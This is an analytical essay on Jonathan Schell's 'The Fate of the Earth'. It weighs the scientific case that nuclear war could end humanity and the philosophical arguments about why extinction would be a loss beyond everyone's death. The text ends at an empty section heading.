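# Jonathan Schell's The Fate of the Earth and the ethics of human extinction

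## Who was Jonathan Schell, and could nuclear war really end humanity?

Jonathan Schell (1943–2014) was an American journalist who wrote *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war and human extinction. He argued that a full-scale nuclear war could end the human species, and that this would be a loss separate from the deaths of everyone then alive. To be safe from it, he thought, nations would have to give up both their nuclear arms and their sovereignty. Whether nuclear war could cause human extinction is a question of physics, chemistry and biology, and if it clearly could not, the rest of the book would lose most of its urgency.

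Schell came to the subject as a war reporter. In January 1967, at twenty-three, he flew to Saigon, got a press pass by claiming to write for Harvard's student newspaper, and watched an American operation that destroyed the village of Ben Suc. His account ran in *The New Yorker* and became his first book, *The Village of Ben Suc* (1967). *The Military Half* (1968) described American bombing and ground operations in two other South Vietnamese provinces, and *The Time of Illusion* (1976) grew out of his essays on Richard Nixon's presidency.

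*The New Yorker* printed the essays that make up *The Fate of the Earth* in February 1982, and Alfred A. Knopf published them as a book that April. The first part, "A Republic of Insects and Grass", describes what a full-scale nuclear war would do to people and nature. The second, "The Second Death", is named after Schell's term for human extinction and asks what it would mean. The third, "The Choice", attacks nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing a nuclear attack by threatening devastating retaliation.

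### The arsenal of 1982

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei or fusing light ones, and its power is usually measured by the weight of TNT that would make an equal explosion. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 equalled about 12,500 tons. By Schell's count, the world in 1982 held about 50,000 warheads with a combined power of roughly twenty billion tons, or 1.6 million times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had enough warheads to threaten the human species.

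Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, showed that we cannot infer extinction by multiplying such figures. If each ton of explosive at Hiroshima killed ten people, then at the same rate 6,500 megatons (a megaton is a million tons) would kill 65 billion, more than twelve times the population of the world at the time. But a bomb a thousand times larger, dropped on Hiroshima, could have killed only the people who were there, perhaps 250,000.

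Schell complained that American and Soviet leaders spoke loosely of doom, without distinguishing between the ruin of the nations at war, the end of civilisation, the extinction of humanity and the death of all life on earth. He wanted each judged separately because the right political response might differ. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that blast, heat and radiation would kill every person, and he didn't expect worldwide fallout to do so either. A 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, one of his main sources, had estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would expose each person in the Northern Hemisphere to four rems (a unit of radiation dose) over twenty to thirty years, and each person in the Southern to a third of that. That would raise the death rate from cancer by about two per cent. Schell feared instead that the war "might render the biosphere unfit for human survival".

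### From the fireball to the food chain

The heat of a nuclear explosion makes nitrogen and oxygen in the surrounding air combine into nitrogen oxides. The cloud from a big bomb lifts them into the stratosphere (which begins ten to fifteen kilometres up), where they destroy ozone. Ozone makes up at most ten parts per million of the air by weight, but it absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that breaks down DNA and slows photosynthesis, and life on land evolved beneath it.

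The Academy had estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would reduce ozone by 30 to 70 per cent in the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent in the Southern. The ranges are wide partly because the Academy could not say whether the war would multiply the nitric oxide in the stratosphere by five or by fifty. Schell asked Michael McElroy, an atmospheric physicist at Harvard, whether the figures still held. McElroy answered that nobody had redone the work for such large amounts, but guessed that the old estimates "would not be far off".

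Schell again relied on the Academy for the biology, along with the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, a study of man-made disturbances of the atmosphere that the US Department of Transportation had commissioned in the mid-1970s. At 70 per cent ozone loss, an unprotected person outdoors could suffer disabling sunburn in about ten minutes. Survivors who left their fallout shelters would have to go back in, and nobody could farm. People could protect their eyes with goggles if enough had been made, but animals would have no such protection. Frederick Urbach, who studied ultraviolet damage at Temple University, told Schell that corneal injury would begin "much above fifty per cent" ozone loss and that repeated injury would permanently blind animals, including birds and insects.

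Blinded insects would not pollinate plants, and the ultraviolet light would also harm the plants directly. Some crops proved resistant in experiments, but the Academy expected strong ultraviolet light to scald or kill others, including tomatoes, beans, peas and onions. In the sea, the light would endanger the single-celled organisms at the bottom of the food chain. Schell described experiments on one alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardi*, which dives when the sun comes out. It normally gets deep enough in time, but if ozone is reduced by 16 per cent, the light kills it on the way down.

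Schell gave climate far less space than ultraviolet light, though climate turned out to be the greater danger. The Academy expected ozone loss to cool the earth's surface by at most about one degree Fahrenheit, and Schell added roughly another degree for dust and smoke. He thought even this much cooling would matter, since it might wipe out wheat-growing in Canada and shift the Asian monsoons.

### How Schell argues from ignorance

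None of these harms amounts to extinction, and Schell did not claim to have calculated their combined effect. He relied instead on how little anyone knew. Nuclear weapons had repeatedly turned out to have unexpected harmful effects, and he saw no reason to think that all of them had been found. In 1954, the designers of a test at Bikini were amazed when fallout landed on islanders and American servicemen at supposedly safe distances. Scientists later discovered the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that wrecks electrical equipment, and in the 1970s they recognized the threat to the ozone layer.

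He also thought that part of the ignorance was permanent. Extinction itself, he wrote, "fixes the boundary to what we can know about extinction". Scientists settle such questions by experiment, but there is only one earth to experiment on, and nobody can test how many megatons it takes to exterminate humanity without risking that outcome.

So the conclusion at the end of the book's first part rests on a list of possible harms, on the likelihood that they would interact in ways no one could guess, and on the likelihood that the list was too short. From these he inferred that a full-scale nuclear war "could lead to the extinction of mankind". He added at once that to call extinction certain would be a misrepresentation, and that to rule it out would be one too. The war might never come. If it came, the two sides might hold weapons back, the global effects might be moderate, or the living world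 might prove tougher than he feared. He even allowed that these were substantial reasons for thinking extinction unlikely. (He went on to argue that policy should treat the possibility as a certainty all the same, which is a claim about ethics.)

This reasoning supports little more than the claim that nuclear war could end humanity. Uncertainty about how ecosystems would respond widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions, and Schell neither gave a probability of extinction nor had a way to estimate one. The past surprises he listed support his argument somewhat, since they all made nuclear war look worse. But a nuclear war could be much worse than expected and still leave a great many people alive.

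### Brian Martin's objection

The most detailed early attack on this part of the book came from inside the peace movement, from Brian Martin, a physicist at the Australian National University whose research included models of the stratosphere. He had read the same sources as Schell and found no sign that extinction was more than a remote possibility. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, a paper that three magazines did not publish, Martin (1983) attributed the difference to Schell's method. He wrote that Schell kept "taking worst interpretations and bending the evidence", and that a worst case introduced as a possibility "becomes implicitly a certainty for later discussion, with qualifications dropped".

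Martin concluded that the ultraviolet danger now appeared "negligible", because only explosions above roughly a megaton lift much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere, and both superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with greater numbers of smaller ones. Schell imagined 10,000 megatons falling on the United States alone, but Martin put the entire Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 and doubted that half of it would arrive. Martin also questioned whether ozone loss would blind people and animals, since sunlight at the equator passes through about half as much ozone as in the middle latitudes, yet blindness is no more common there.

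Martin estimated that a major nuclear war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly, and that famine and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. About four billion people would survive, most of them physically unharmed, in South America, Africa, India, South-East Asia and other regions that few bombs would hit.

The charge that Schell dropped his qualifications is unfair to his conclusion, but partly true of the steps leading up to it. Martin quoted the list of harms on page 93 at length but left out the next paragraph, in which Schell goes through every way extinction might fail to happen. The ten-minute sunburn, however, was predicted for the maximum ozone loss in the Northern Hemisphere, 70 per cent. The summary list omits that condition and qualifies the claim only with the word "possible" at the start of a very long sentence. In the same list, insects, birds and beasts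 go blind "all over the world", which Schell's own figures do not support for the Southern Hemisphere. Urbach's threshold for blindness was above 50 per cent, and the Academy's highest figure for that hemisphere, at 10,000 megatons, was 40.

### Nuclear winter

In mid-1982, within months of the book's publication, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere for months. In *The global health effects of nuclear war* (1982), Martin accepted that the middle northern latitudes might lose 90 per cent or more of their light, and that a lost harvest could mean widespread starvation. He did not think this made extinction likely, and when a critic pressed him on the point in 1984, he still held that "nuclear doomsdayism" harmed the peace movement.

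In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan tested the idea with climate models and called the result nuclear winter. Peace Calendar, a peace-movement newspaper, reported the most startling case, in which smoke from cities hit by only 100 megatons might block about 95 per cent of sunlight and chill the interiors of continents below minus 20 degrees Celsius. Schell had allowed for one degree Fahrenheit of cooling from dust and smoke together. Sagan (1983) noted that critics had called popular works on extinction, including Schell's, disreputable, and that others had issued equally dire warnings.

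Larger studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme of those first freezing predictions but kept the general finding of catastrophic cooling, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The mechanism behind the predictions has held up better than the figures. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities send smoke into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it spreads around the globe and dims the sun for years.

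Since 2007, researchers have mostly studied two cases. A war between India and Pakistan might put 5 teragrams (5 million tonnes) of soot into the stratosphere, and a war between the United States and Russia might put 150 teragrams there. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, reports an estimate by Xia and colleagues that over two billion people could die after the smaller war and over five billion after the larger one. It also reports that Reisner and colleagues expect much less soot and milder consequences.

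Scientists largely agree that a great mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. Ross observes that university scientists and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. He sides with the universities and suspects the laboratories of protecting an aggressive nuclear strategy. The laboratories' stake in the answer is a good reason to check their assumptions, but it does not settle how much of a bombed city would burn.

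Ozone loss is again a concern, for a different reason. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the stratosphere, and the heat speeds up the destruction of ozone, so Martin's point about smaller warheads no longer settles whether a war would severely damage the ozone layer. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, used simulations in which the 5-teragram war destroys about 25 to 40 per cent of the world's ozone and the 150-teragram war destroys about 75 per cent when the loss peaks, slightly more than the worst figure in Schell's book. In the larger war, soot at first shades the ground. As it clears, the ultraviolet index in the tropics climbs past 35, when the World Health Organization calls anything over 11 extreme.

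Scientists also disagree on the details here. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reported conference results in which the smaller, tropical war damaged ozone as badly as the larger northern one, but in the simulations Xu and colleagues used, the larger war destroyed two to three times as much.

Xu and colleagues calculated up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century after the smaller war, and slightly fewer than normal after the larger one, because smoke would block sunlight at first. These numbers are far smaller than the famine estimates, but they cover only skin cancer and assume that people spend as much time outdoors as before. Schell's argument relied mostly on the effects on crops, wild plants and animals, which "remain to be quantified", so after more than forty years nobody has properly tested the middle steps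 of his argument.

### The National Academies return to the question

Congress asked for a new assessment in 2021, and the National Academies, whose 1975 report Schell had used, delivered it in June 2025. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* describes four wars for future researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It contains no new modeling and no estimate of deaths or the chance of extinction, and it leaves out radioactive fallout, as the committee's instructions required.

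The committee listed what is not known at each link in the causal chain. Modern cities may not burn like those of the 1940s, since they contain different materials, and a blast can put fires out as well as start them. Rubble may burn differently from standing buildings. No one can yet reliably predict how high the smoke would rise, which determines whether it lasts for weeks or years. Models of ocean life have rarely combined dim light with strong ultraviolet radiation. Each uncertainty feeds into the next, and the committee judged that they prevent precise figures for the outcome of any given war.

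Nuclear arsenals have undoubtedly shrunk since Schell's time. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the total at about 12,500 warheads, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. The National Academies committee judged that plausible wars today would involve far fewer warheads and far less yield than those in the early nuclear winter studies. It assumed that each side would fire about half its arsenal.

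### Famine and extinction

There is serious evidence that nuclear war could cause mass famine, but the outcome depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. If a large war put around 150 teragrams there, harvests would fail across much of the world for years, and most of the dead would be people far from any explosion. Martin's estimate that four billion people would survive mostly unharmed was a fair reading of the literature in 1982, but it is not a safe assumption now. If the weapons laboratories are right about the soot, the toll would be much lower, though direct deaths alone could still run into the hundreds of millions. A United Nations panel is due to report on these questions in 2027.

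The case for extinction is much weaker. Five billion deaths would leave roughly three billion people alive. To end the species, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in every kind of place where humans live, and nuclear winter would be less severe in some places than others. The 2025 study *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* uses modelled crop yields for New Zealand, which fall to about 39 per cent of normal in the worse of its two soot cases. That would be a disaster for a farming country, but people could live on what remained. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge a nuclear war "unlikely to bring about extinction directly".

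The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon has suggested a higher upper limit. In the abstract for an October 2026 lecture at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), he wrote that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could exceed those from blast tenfold, "approaching the population of the planet". He compared the effects with those of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which was physically similar but more extreme and wiped out about three-quarters of known species. The comparison shows that darkness and cold can drive species extinct, but not that they would do so to humans, who can store food, make clothes and plan for the next harvest.

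If a nuclear war did lead to extinction, it would more likely do so through later disasters than directly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect a nuclear war to leave the survivors much less able to cope with other threats. They might then be too few and too poor to recover from a pandemic or another war that humanity could have withstood before. No one has a good estimate of how likely that is.

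## Why did Schell count extinction as a loss beyond everyone's death?

In "The Second Death", the middle part of his book, Schell argues that if a nuclear war killed everyone on earth, it would cut short billions of lives and also cancel every later generation. He calls the cancelling of future generations a "separate, distinct loss" that would be "in a sense even huger" than all the deaths. Here, "the further loss" means whatever is bad about extinction beyond the suffering and early deaths of the people alive when it happens.

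The title comes from Genesis, where God makes Adam and Eve mortal for eating from the tree of knowledge. By learning to release nuclear energy, Schell wrote, humanity "has eaten more deeply" of the same fruit, and now faces the death of the species as well. The chapter runs to about eighty pages and often circles back on itself, but its main argument has eight steps:

1. Extinction by nuclear war would involve two losses: the early deaths of everyone alive, and the cancellation of everyone who would have lived later.
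2. Either loss could happen without the other, so the cancellation is not just the deaths counted again.
3. People live in a common world that past generations made and that needs future ones to carry it on.
4. Every standard of worth assumes that people exist. No such standard can measure humanity as a whole, and nothing of worth within human life can justify ending it.
5. But the dead will not miss human life, and people who never exist cannot miss it either, so extinction seems to be a loss to nobody.
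6. Living people do lose something, because the prospect of extinction damages whatever they do that relies on a future.
7. Future people matter for more than their use to the living, however. If we let them exist, they can be glad of it.
8. We should therefore want them to be born for their own sakes, and each generation has an obligation to survive so that they can be.

### The war with survivors and the sterilising substance

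Schell distinguished the loss of human lives from the loss of future generations by imagining two catastrophes. In one, a full-scale nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million alive on a habitable earth, and their descendants may one day restore the population to its former size. In the other, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everyone but does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day", but humanity would gradually die out.

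The war with survivors contains early deaths on an enormous scale, but humanity continues. The sterilisation contains no early deaths, and humanity ends. A war that caused extinction would combine the two. Schell insisted on the distinction because he feared that people would be too stunned by the billions of deaths to notice the other loss behind them. (Derek Parfit's better-known comparison of two wars appeared two years later.)

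Both cases have complications. Sterilised people would grieve for the children they could not have and grow old with nobody younger to look after them, so a reader who finds the case horrifying may be reacting partly to that. The war with survivors would also prevent a great many births, since the population might take centuries to recover. The cases isolate the end of the line of generations, which is not quite the same as a smaller number of future people.

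### The common world

Schell took the idea of a common world, which consists of cities, institutions, art and science, from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she contrasted it with the private realm of feelings, thoughts and sensations, which ends with each person's death. People enter the common world at birth and leave it when they die, but it lasts because they speak, write and build in public, where later people can find the results. Schell added that without a common world nobody could even fear extinction; the last passenger pigeon, for example, did not know it was the last.

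Schell found a related thought in Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, who called society a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn because many of its aims take generations to achieve. Burke was attacking the French Revolution, in which he saw one generation destroying the inheritance of centuries. The revolutionaries still left heirs, but Schell argued that nuclear weapons endanger the heirs as well as the inheritance, so each generation must now hand on human life itself along with laws and art.

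Schell explains well how extinction differs from death. When one person dies, the common world remains, and so do the person's work and children. But this difference doesn't yet explain why extinction is bad. If generations are partners, they owe each other something, but the unborn become partners only if they come to exist. The dead did exist, and perhaps we would betray them by letting their work come to nothing. Schell touches on this when he asks each generation to see itself as a delegation chosen by all the dead and all the unborn, but he puts far more weight on the unborn.

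### Why no standard can measure humanity

Schell thought there was no way to say how much humanity's survival is worth compared with, say, freedom or justice. We judge tools by their usefulness, laws by their justice and conduct by its goodness, and all of these standards assume that there are people for whom things can be useful, just or good. Humanity itself isn't useful to anyone, since nobody exists outside it to use it. Nor does it belong to a class of similar things with which we could compare it. If we imagine an alien or a god regretting our absence, we are giving that observer a human mind, and so imagining a survivor.

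So he called humanity "the inexhaustible source of all the possible forms of worth", and not one valuable thing among others. He even denied that we can call the end of the world bad "in any simple or unqualified sense". What he did conclude is that we must never put anything of worth in human life above human life as a whole, which would be like burning down a house to redecorate the living room. (He used this against the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who was willing to stake humanity's existence on freedom, and it fits his claim that the stake in a nuclear war is infinite.)

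The comparison with the house is a good reply to anyone who would destroy humanity to save liberty, because liberty would be lost too. It does much less to explain why extinction is a loss beyond everyone's death. If no standard applies to humanity as a whole, we have no standard by which to call its disappearance a loss. And it may not be true that all worth depends on people. A deer with a broken leg would still be in pain after the last human had died, and many of us would call that bad even with nobody there to judge it. Schell noted that animals share many of our needs, but only in a bracketed remark that he didn't develop.

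### A loss with no loser

Schell recognised the main difficulty himself, which is that extinction looks like the greatest misfortune that could befall humanity, yet it "doesn't seem to happen to anybody". We can sympathise with descendants who might run out of oil or food because we assume that they will exist, but we cannot sympathise in that way with people who never will. Asked who would miss human life, he answered that nobody would, and he inferred that "there cannot be loss when there is no loser".

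Schell tried to understand the problem by comparing extinction with genocide. Arendt had borrowed Kant's phrase "radical evil" for crimes so great that we don't know how to punish or forgive them. Schell suggested that evil becomes radical when it destroys both its victims and the community that would have mourned them, tried the killers or remembered what happened. On this view, genocide is a small extinction within humanity, and human extinction would leave no one at all to respond.

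That is a real difference between extinction and other mass killings, but it concerns the people who are killed and does not make the unborn generations victims. Schell still wrote as if they were. He called extinction "the murder of the future" and held that a mass suicide to which everyone alive agreed would still be wrong, because it would cancel the "unconsulted and completely innocent future generations". But people who will never exist cannot be consulted, and by his own account they cannot be harmed.

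### The damage to the living

One of Schell's two replies is that although nobody will experience being extinct, the threat of extinction already harms the living. He thought that knowing extinction may come spoiled whatever people did that relied on a future. In his view, couples marry in front of witnesses because the world has a stake in its own continuation, and a world that may end at any moment is "poor soil" for lasting love. Politicians promise a better life to grandchildren who may never be born because of the politicians' own weapons. Artists, who had always feared that posterity would forget them, now had to fear that there would be none. He saw signs of the damage in pornography, which he saw as desire cut off from everything beyond the moment, and in the "happenings" in the art of his time, which left no lasting work.

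These signs are weak, because pornography and performance art have many possible causes and Schell gave no evidence that nuclear weapons were among them. He conceded that "no one can prove that it alters the way we live". He also said that most people had ignored the danger for thirty-six years, and counted their calm as another symptom. Since he treated both dread and indifference as evidence that the threat is damaging us, it is hard to see what could count against his claim.

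The philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed the idea more carefully. In *The Afterlife* (2012), the lectures on which he based *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He borrowed a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. As in Schell's sterilisation case, nobody's life is cut short. James's characters sink into lassitude and depression, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare they lose interest even in food, sex and nature. Scheffler conjectured that real people would also stop valuing much of what they do. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, includes scientific and medical research among the examples.

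Schell had imagined a similar case, in which the last generation, sterilised, found marriage, politics and learning futile, and he wondered whether they would want to go on living at all. But extinction is certain in both his case and Scheffler's, whereas in 1982 it was only possible, so the conjecture could be true without supporting Schell's diagnosis of his own society. People might also cope better than either writer expected, because friendship, music and care for the dying do not depend on there being later generations.

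Even if the despair would be as bad as Scheffler thought, it would still need explaining. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston described it as a response to "another catastrophe taking place after your death". If so, people would despair because they already thought extinction was a catastrophe. Their despair therefore cannot be what makes it one, and we would still have to ask whether they were right. Jefferson McMahan, who reviewed Schell's book for the London Review of Books in July 1982, objected more simply that other things could blight our lives just as badly without being as dreadful as extinction. The damage to the living also cannot explain what would be wrong with an extinction that nobody foresaw.

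This reply is only part of Schell's view, though some admirers have treated it as the whole. He called the effects on the living "only the side effects" of a failure to value future people themselves. Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction*, for example, praises him for making "not one false move in philosophical reasoning", and contrasts his concern for what living people would lose with the utilitarian concern for the happiness of people who would never exist.

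### People who could be glad to exist

Schell thought that if we valued unborn generations only as an audience for our art, or as workers to finish what we started, we would be using them as a vain philanthropist uses the poor. So he asked about survival instead of extinction. Although people who never exist cannot regret it, people who do exist can be glad that earlier generations let them exist. In his view, then, we should first want people to be born "for their own sakes".

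Schell compared this wish to the love of parents who want a child before there is one to love. He thought living people should treat one another as brothers and all think of themselves as parents of the unborn, whether or not they have children. He linked brotherhood to the commandment not to kill and parenthood to the commandment to be fruitful and multiply, though he did not mean the latter as a demand for more babies.

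Schell acknowledged that extinction contains no suffering, while survival will bring illness, grief and injustice to people who would otherwise have escaped them, and that we cannot choose to pass on only the good parts of life. "Survival means disaster", he wrote, for as long as accidents and folly continue. Like Job, he accepted creation along with the suffering in it. That may be admirable, but he defended this view by appealing to parental love and religious faith, and a reader unmoved by those will want to know why the happy lives should outweigh the miserable ones.

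### Does gladness give us a reason to create people?

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) found Schell eloquent on how much the living would lose, but thought Schell had not justified the importance he gave to future generations. McMahan considered Schell's crucial assumptions "both controversial and undefended", and set out to defend them himself.

He began with the case of a person whose life would be so miserable that it would be worse than no life at all. Almost everyone agrees that, other things being equal, it would be wrong to create such a person, and the natural explanation is that doing so would be bad for that person. If giving someone a miserable life harms them, giving someone a good life should benefit them. We have some reason to benefit people, and not only to avoid harming them, so we have a reason to create people who would have good lives. Extinction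 would withhold that benefit from an enormous number of people.

The strongest reply draws on the person-affecting view, according to which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists at some time. McMahan discussed a version he called the Complainant Requirement, which holds that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone for whom it is bad. A child born to misery will have grounds for complaint, but a happy child who is never conceived will not exist to complain. Most of us similarly think that a couple do wrong if they knowingly create a wretched life, but wrong nobody if they decide against children, however happy the children would have been. Clifton (2025) reports in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* that many philosophers say we have reason to make people happy but no such reason to create happy people.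 If they are right, the sterilising substance would be bad only for the people it sterilised.

McMahan rejected the requirement because of an example from Parfit. In it, a government chooses a policy that slightly benefits people now but lowers the quality of life in the distant future, though life then is still worth living. The policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, so eventually no one alive would have existed without it. Choosing the policy still seems wrong, even though it made none of these future people worse off.

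The example is good evidence that an act can be wrong without a victim, but not that we do wrong by failing to create people. People will exist whichever policy the government picks, and the choice affects how well they live. Someone could care a great deal about how well people live and still think it unimportant whether any people exist. McMahan accepted his conclusion "by default", because he knew of no other way to avoid it, but he did not consider this distinction.

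A better argument for counting happy lives starts from Schell's admission about suffering. Any human future will include some wretched lives. If those count against letting humanity continue, and happy lives count for nothing, then we should prefer extinction even to a future in which almost everyone flourishes. Few people can believe that, so good lives must count at least enough to make up for bad ones. A defender of the person-affecting view might accept this but hold that good lives can only cancel misery, and can never make it better that people exist. Extinction would then be no loss apart from its effects on the living. This position is consistent, but its defenders need to explain why happiness should matter only as compensation.

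### One planet or two

Even if good lives add value, the loss of future lives may not explain why extinction in particular would be so terrible. In the 1982 review, McMahan imagined that humanity could settle a second planet and roughly double the number of people who will ever live. Failing to settle it would deny life to about as many people as extinction would. If only the number and quality of lives matter, the two outcomes are equally bad, which hardly anyone believes.

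Four years later McMahan thought he had the solution. He argued that extinction would also take much of the meaning out of living people's lives and end the development of human culture, whereas staying on one planet would do neither. He now called his earlier criticism of Schell unjust, because the ideas behind the solution were implicit in Schell's book.

In McMahan's solution, culture and the outlook of the living make all the difference between losing a planet and losing humanity. Schell discusses both in his pages on the common world, but they fit poorly with what he said mattered most. He insisted that books, paintings and governments exist for the sake of life, not the other way round. His image of parenthood might have served him better, since parents who want a child do not usually want as many as possible. But wanting the family to continue is different from wanting each possible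 child to exist for its own sake.

Judging outcomes by total happiness has other problems. It implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid this, McMahan treated quality of life as a separate value and held that below a certain level, no number of extra lives could make up for a further fall in quality. Clifton points out that a dystopia might contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total cannot explain why losing the utopia would be terrible but losing the dystopia would not. He considers whether the value of rational activity explains it better.

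Philosophers have proposed several such values, including the "final" value of humanity, or its value for its own sake. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) grants that these values seem more plausible at first, but concludes that we should base our reasons to prevent extinction on the welfare of future lives alone. Schell never chose between these positions. McMahan pointed out in 1982 that Schell did not distinguish the idea that human life is valuable in itself from the idea that people benefit from being created.

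### If humanity must end some day

Schell took hope from the idea that although each person's death is inevitable, "extinction can be avoided". Strictly speaking, it can only be put off, since the sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable and no refuge elsewhere is likely to last for ever. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. He accepts that people ordinarily want successors, as they want children, to leave behind something they value. But other considerations can override this concern, especially if the successors would face serious harm.

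Everyone dies, but dying at thirty is still worse than dying at ninety because the person loses sixty years of life. This comparison doesn't explain why extinction would be a loss beyond everyone's death, because humanity is not a person who could lose those years. It meets the same problem as Schell's view, which is that extinction leaves no one to suffer the loss.

*Unfinished Business (2023)* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business undone. This gives us a reason to care when extinction happens that doesn't depend on anyone suffering a loss or on the total amount of happiness. It is close to what Schell took from Burke, and it would explain why extinction next year would be worse than extinction after a billion years of achievement. But it would give us no reason to carry on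 once the business was finished, and Schell refused to value people only for the work they could do. "No human being, living or unborn, should be regarded as an auxiliary", he wrote, and he would have wanted people to be born even if there were nothing left for them to complete.

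## What did Schell want done, and how did readers and critics respond?

Schell accepted that a full-scale nuclear war might leave survivors, but argued that we must act as though it would certainly cause human extinction. He therefore called for abolishing nuclear weapons, conventional weapons and sovereign states. Many readers who shared his alarm thought the remedy hopeless, and two years later he proposed a different one.

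### The infinite stake

Schell moved from risk to duty in one paragraph, on page 95. He argued that people can recover from other disasters, or at least try again, but after extinction nobody gets another chance. He used a "mathematical analogy" in which the probability of extinction may be a fraction, but the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that although possible and certain extinction are very different scientifically, "morally they are the same", and we have "no right to gamble".

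People usually weigh a risk by its expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose keeping nuclear weapons carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction and a disarmament treaty would cut this to 0.01 per cent. If extinction is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite either way, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer the treaty, even though it would make extinction a hundred times less likely. No other policy would have a lower expected loss, since Schell himself thought the risk could never fall to zero.

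A very large finite loss avoids the problem. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a 1 per cent risk has an expected loss of 10 billion lives and a 0.01 per cent risk one of 100 million. The treaty would save 9.9 billion expected lives, more than twice the population of the world in 1982. That would justify enormous effort and expense, and so would a much smaller figure. But a 1 per cent risk is now only a hundredth as bad as certain extinction, so Schell can no longer treat the two as morally the same. He would also need some idea of how far each policy changes the risk, and he had no way to estimate that. (The trillion lives count only if he was right that cancelling future generations is a loss.)

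Schell could instead drop the multiplication and say we should always choose the policy that makes extinction least likely, and consider other values only to break ties. This rule would favour the treaty, and it fits his view that nothing within human life can justify ending it. But it would also require us to accept any tyranny that made extinction even slightly less likely, and Schell did not believe we should.

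### Staking humanity for freedom

Karl Jaspers had reached the opposite conclusion in *The Future of Mankind* (1958). He wrote that all life could be "staked and sacrificed for the sake of the life that is worth living". This view reflects Socrates' belief that living well matters more than staying alive.

Schell accepted that principle for individuals but denied that it extends to the species. Socrates refused to betray his conscience to save his life, but he also stayed in Athens to accept the death sentence when friends urged him to flee. He gave up only his own life, and he thought he was serving his city. A government that risks extinction for the sake of freedom also sacrifices people in other countries and the unborn, none of whom agreed to it. Schell called this "a principle of aggression by a few against all".

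This argument is convincing against anyone who would deliberately end humanity for an ideal. But Jaspers also spoke of staking life, and someone who accepts a small risk of extinction to prevent a likely tyranny hopes that both humanity and freedom will survive. Schell's best answer, a few pages later, is that any political system can change or decline, "whereas extinction is eternal". That is a good reason to think extinction worse than tyranny, though a weaker one if nobody could ever overthrow the tyrants. It doesn't settle how much risk of extinction we should accept to avoid tyranny.

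Schell also saw how governments might abuse his argument. If survival justifies any means, a government that claims to be defending humanity can do anything short of destroying it. He thought there had been signs of this during the détente of the 1970s, when relations between the superpowers eased. Soviet authorities accused their critics of being "wreckers of détente". Richard Nixon invited Americans to accept his violations of the Constitution as a minor sacrifice for peace, and Soviet leaders defended him over Watergate. Nixon's administration kept quiet about Soviet abuses of human rights.

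As a safeguard, Schell adopted the rule, which he found in both Socrates and Christ, that we must not answer evil with evil. He applied it even to crimes that might prevent extinction. The rule is reasonable, but it forbids some acts however much is at stake, so we cannot decide policy by the size of the stakes alone.

### Knowledge that nobody can unlearn

Schell imagined a council with the power to do whatever it took to save humanity from nuclear weapons. It destroys all the weapons, but nations could rebuild them within months. So it destroys the factories, then the factories that make the factories, and finally the blueprints. Engineers could still redraw the blueprints as long as anyone knew the physics. If everyone forgot the physics, someone would probably rediscover it, because, as Schell noted, scientists often make the same discovery independently.

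He also imagined a clock that shows how long people could be sure a nuclear war would not kill them. In 1982 it stood at midnight, because missiles might already be on their way. If the superpowers stored their warheads away from the missiles, it would show the time needed to put the warheads back. If they destroyed the warheads, it would show the time needed to build new ones. Reliable political arrangements would add however long they might last, but every future generation would still need the clock.

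The amount of warning before a nuclear attack is a better guide to policy than Schell's argument that human extinction is an infinite stake. Safety is a matter of degree, so a month's warning is worth having even if the danger never ends.

### Deterrence and sovereignty

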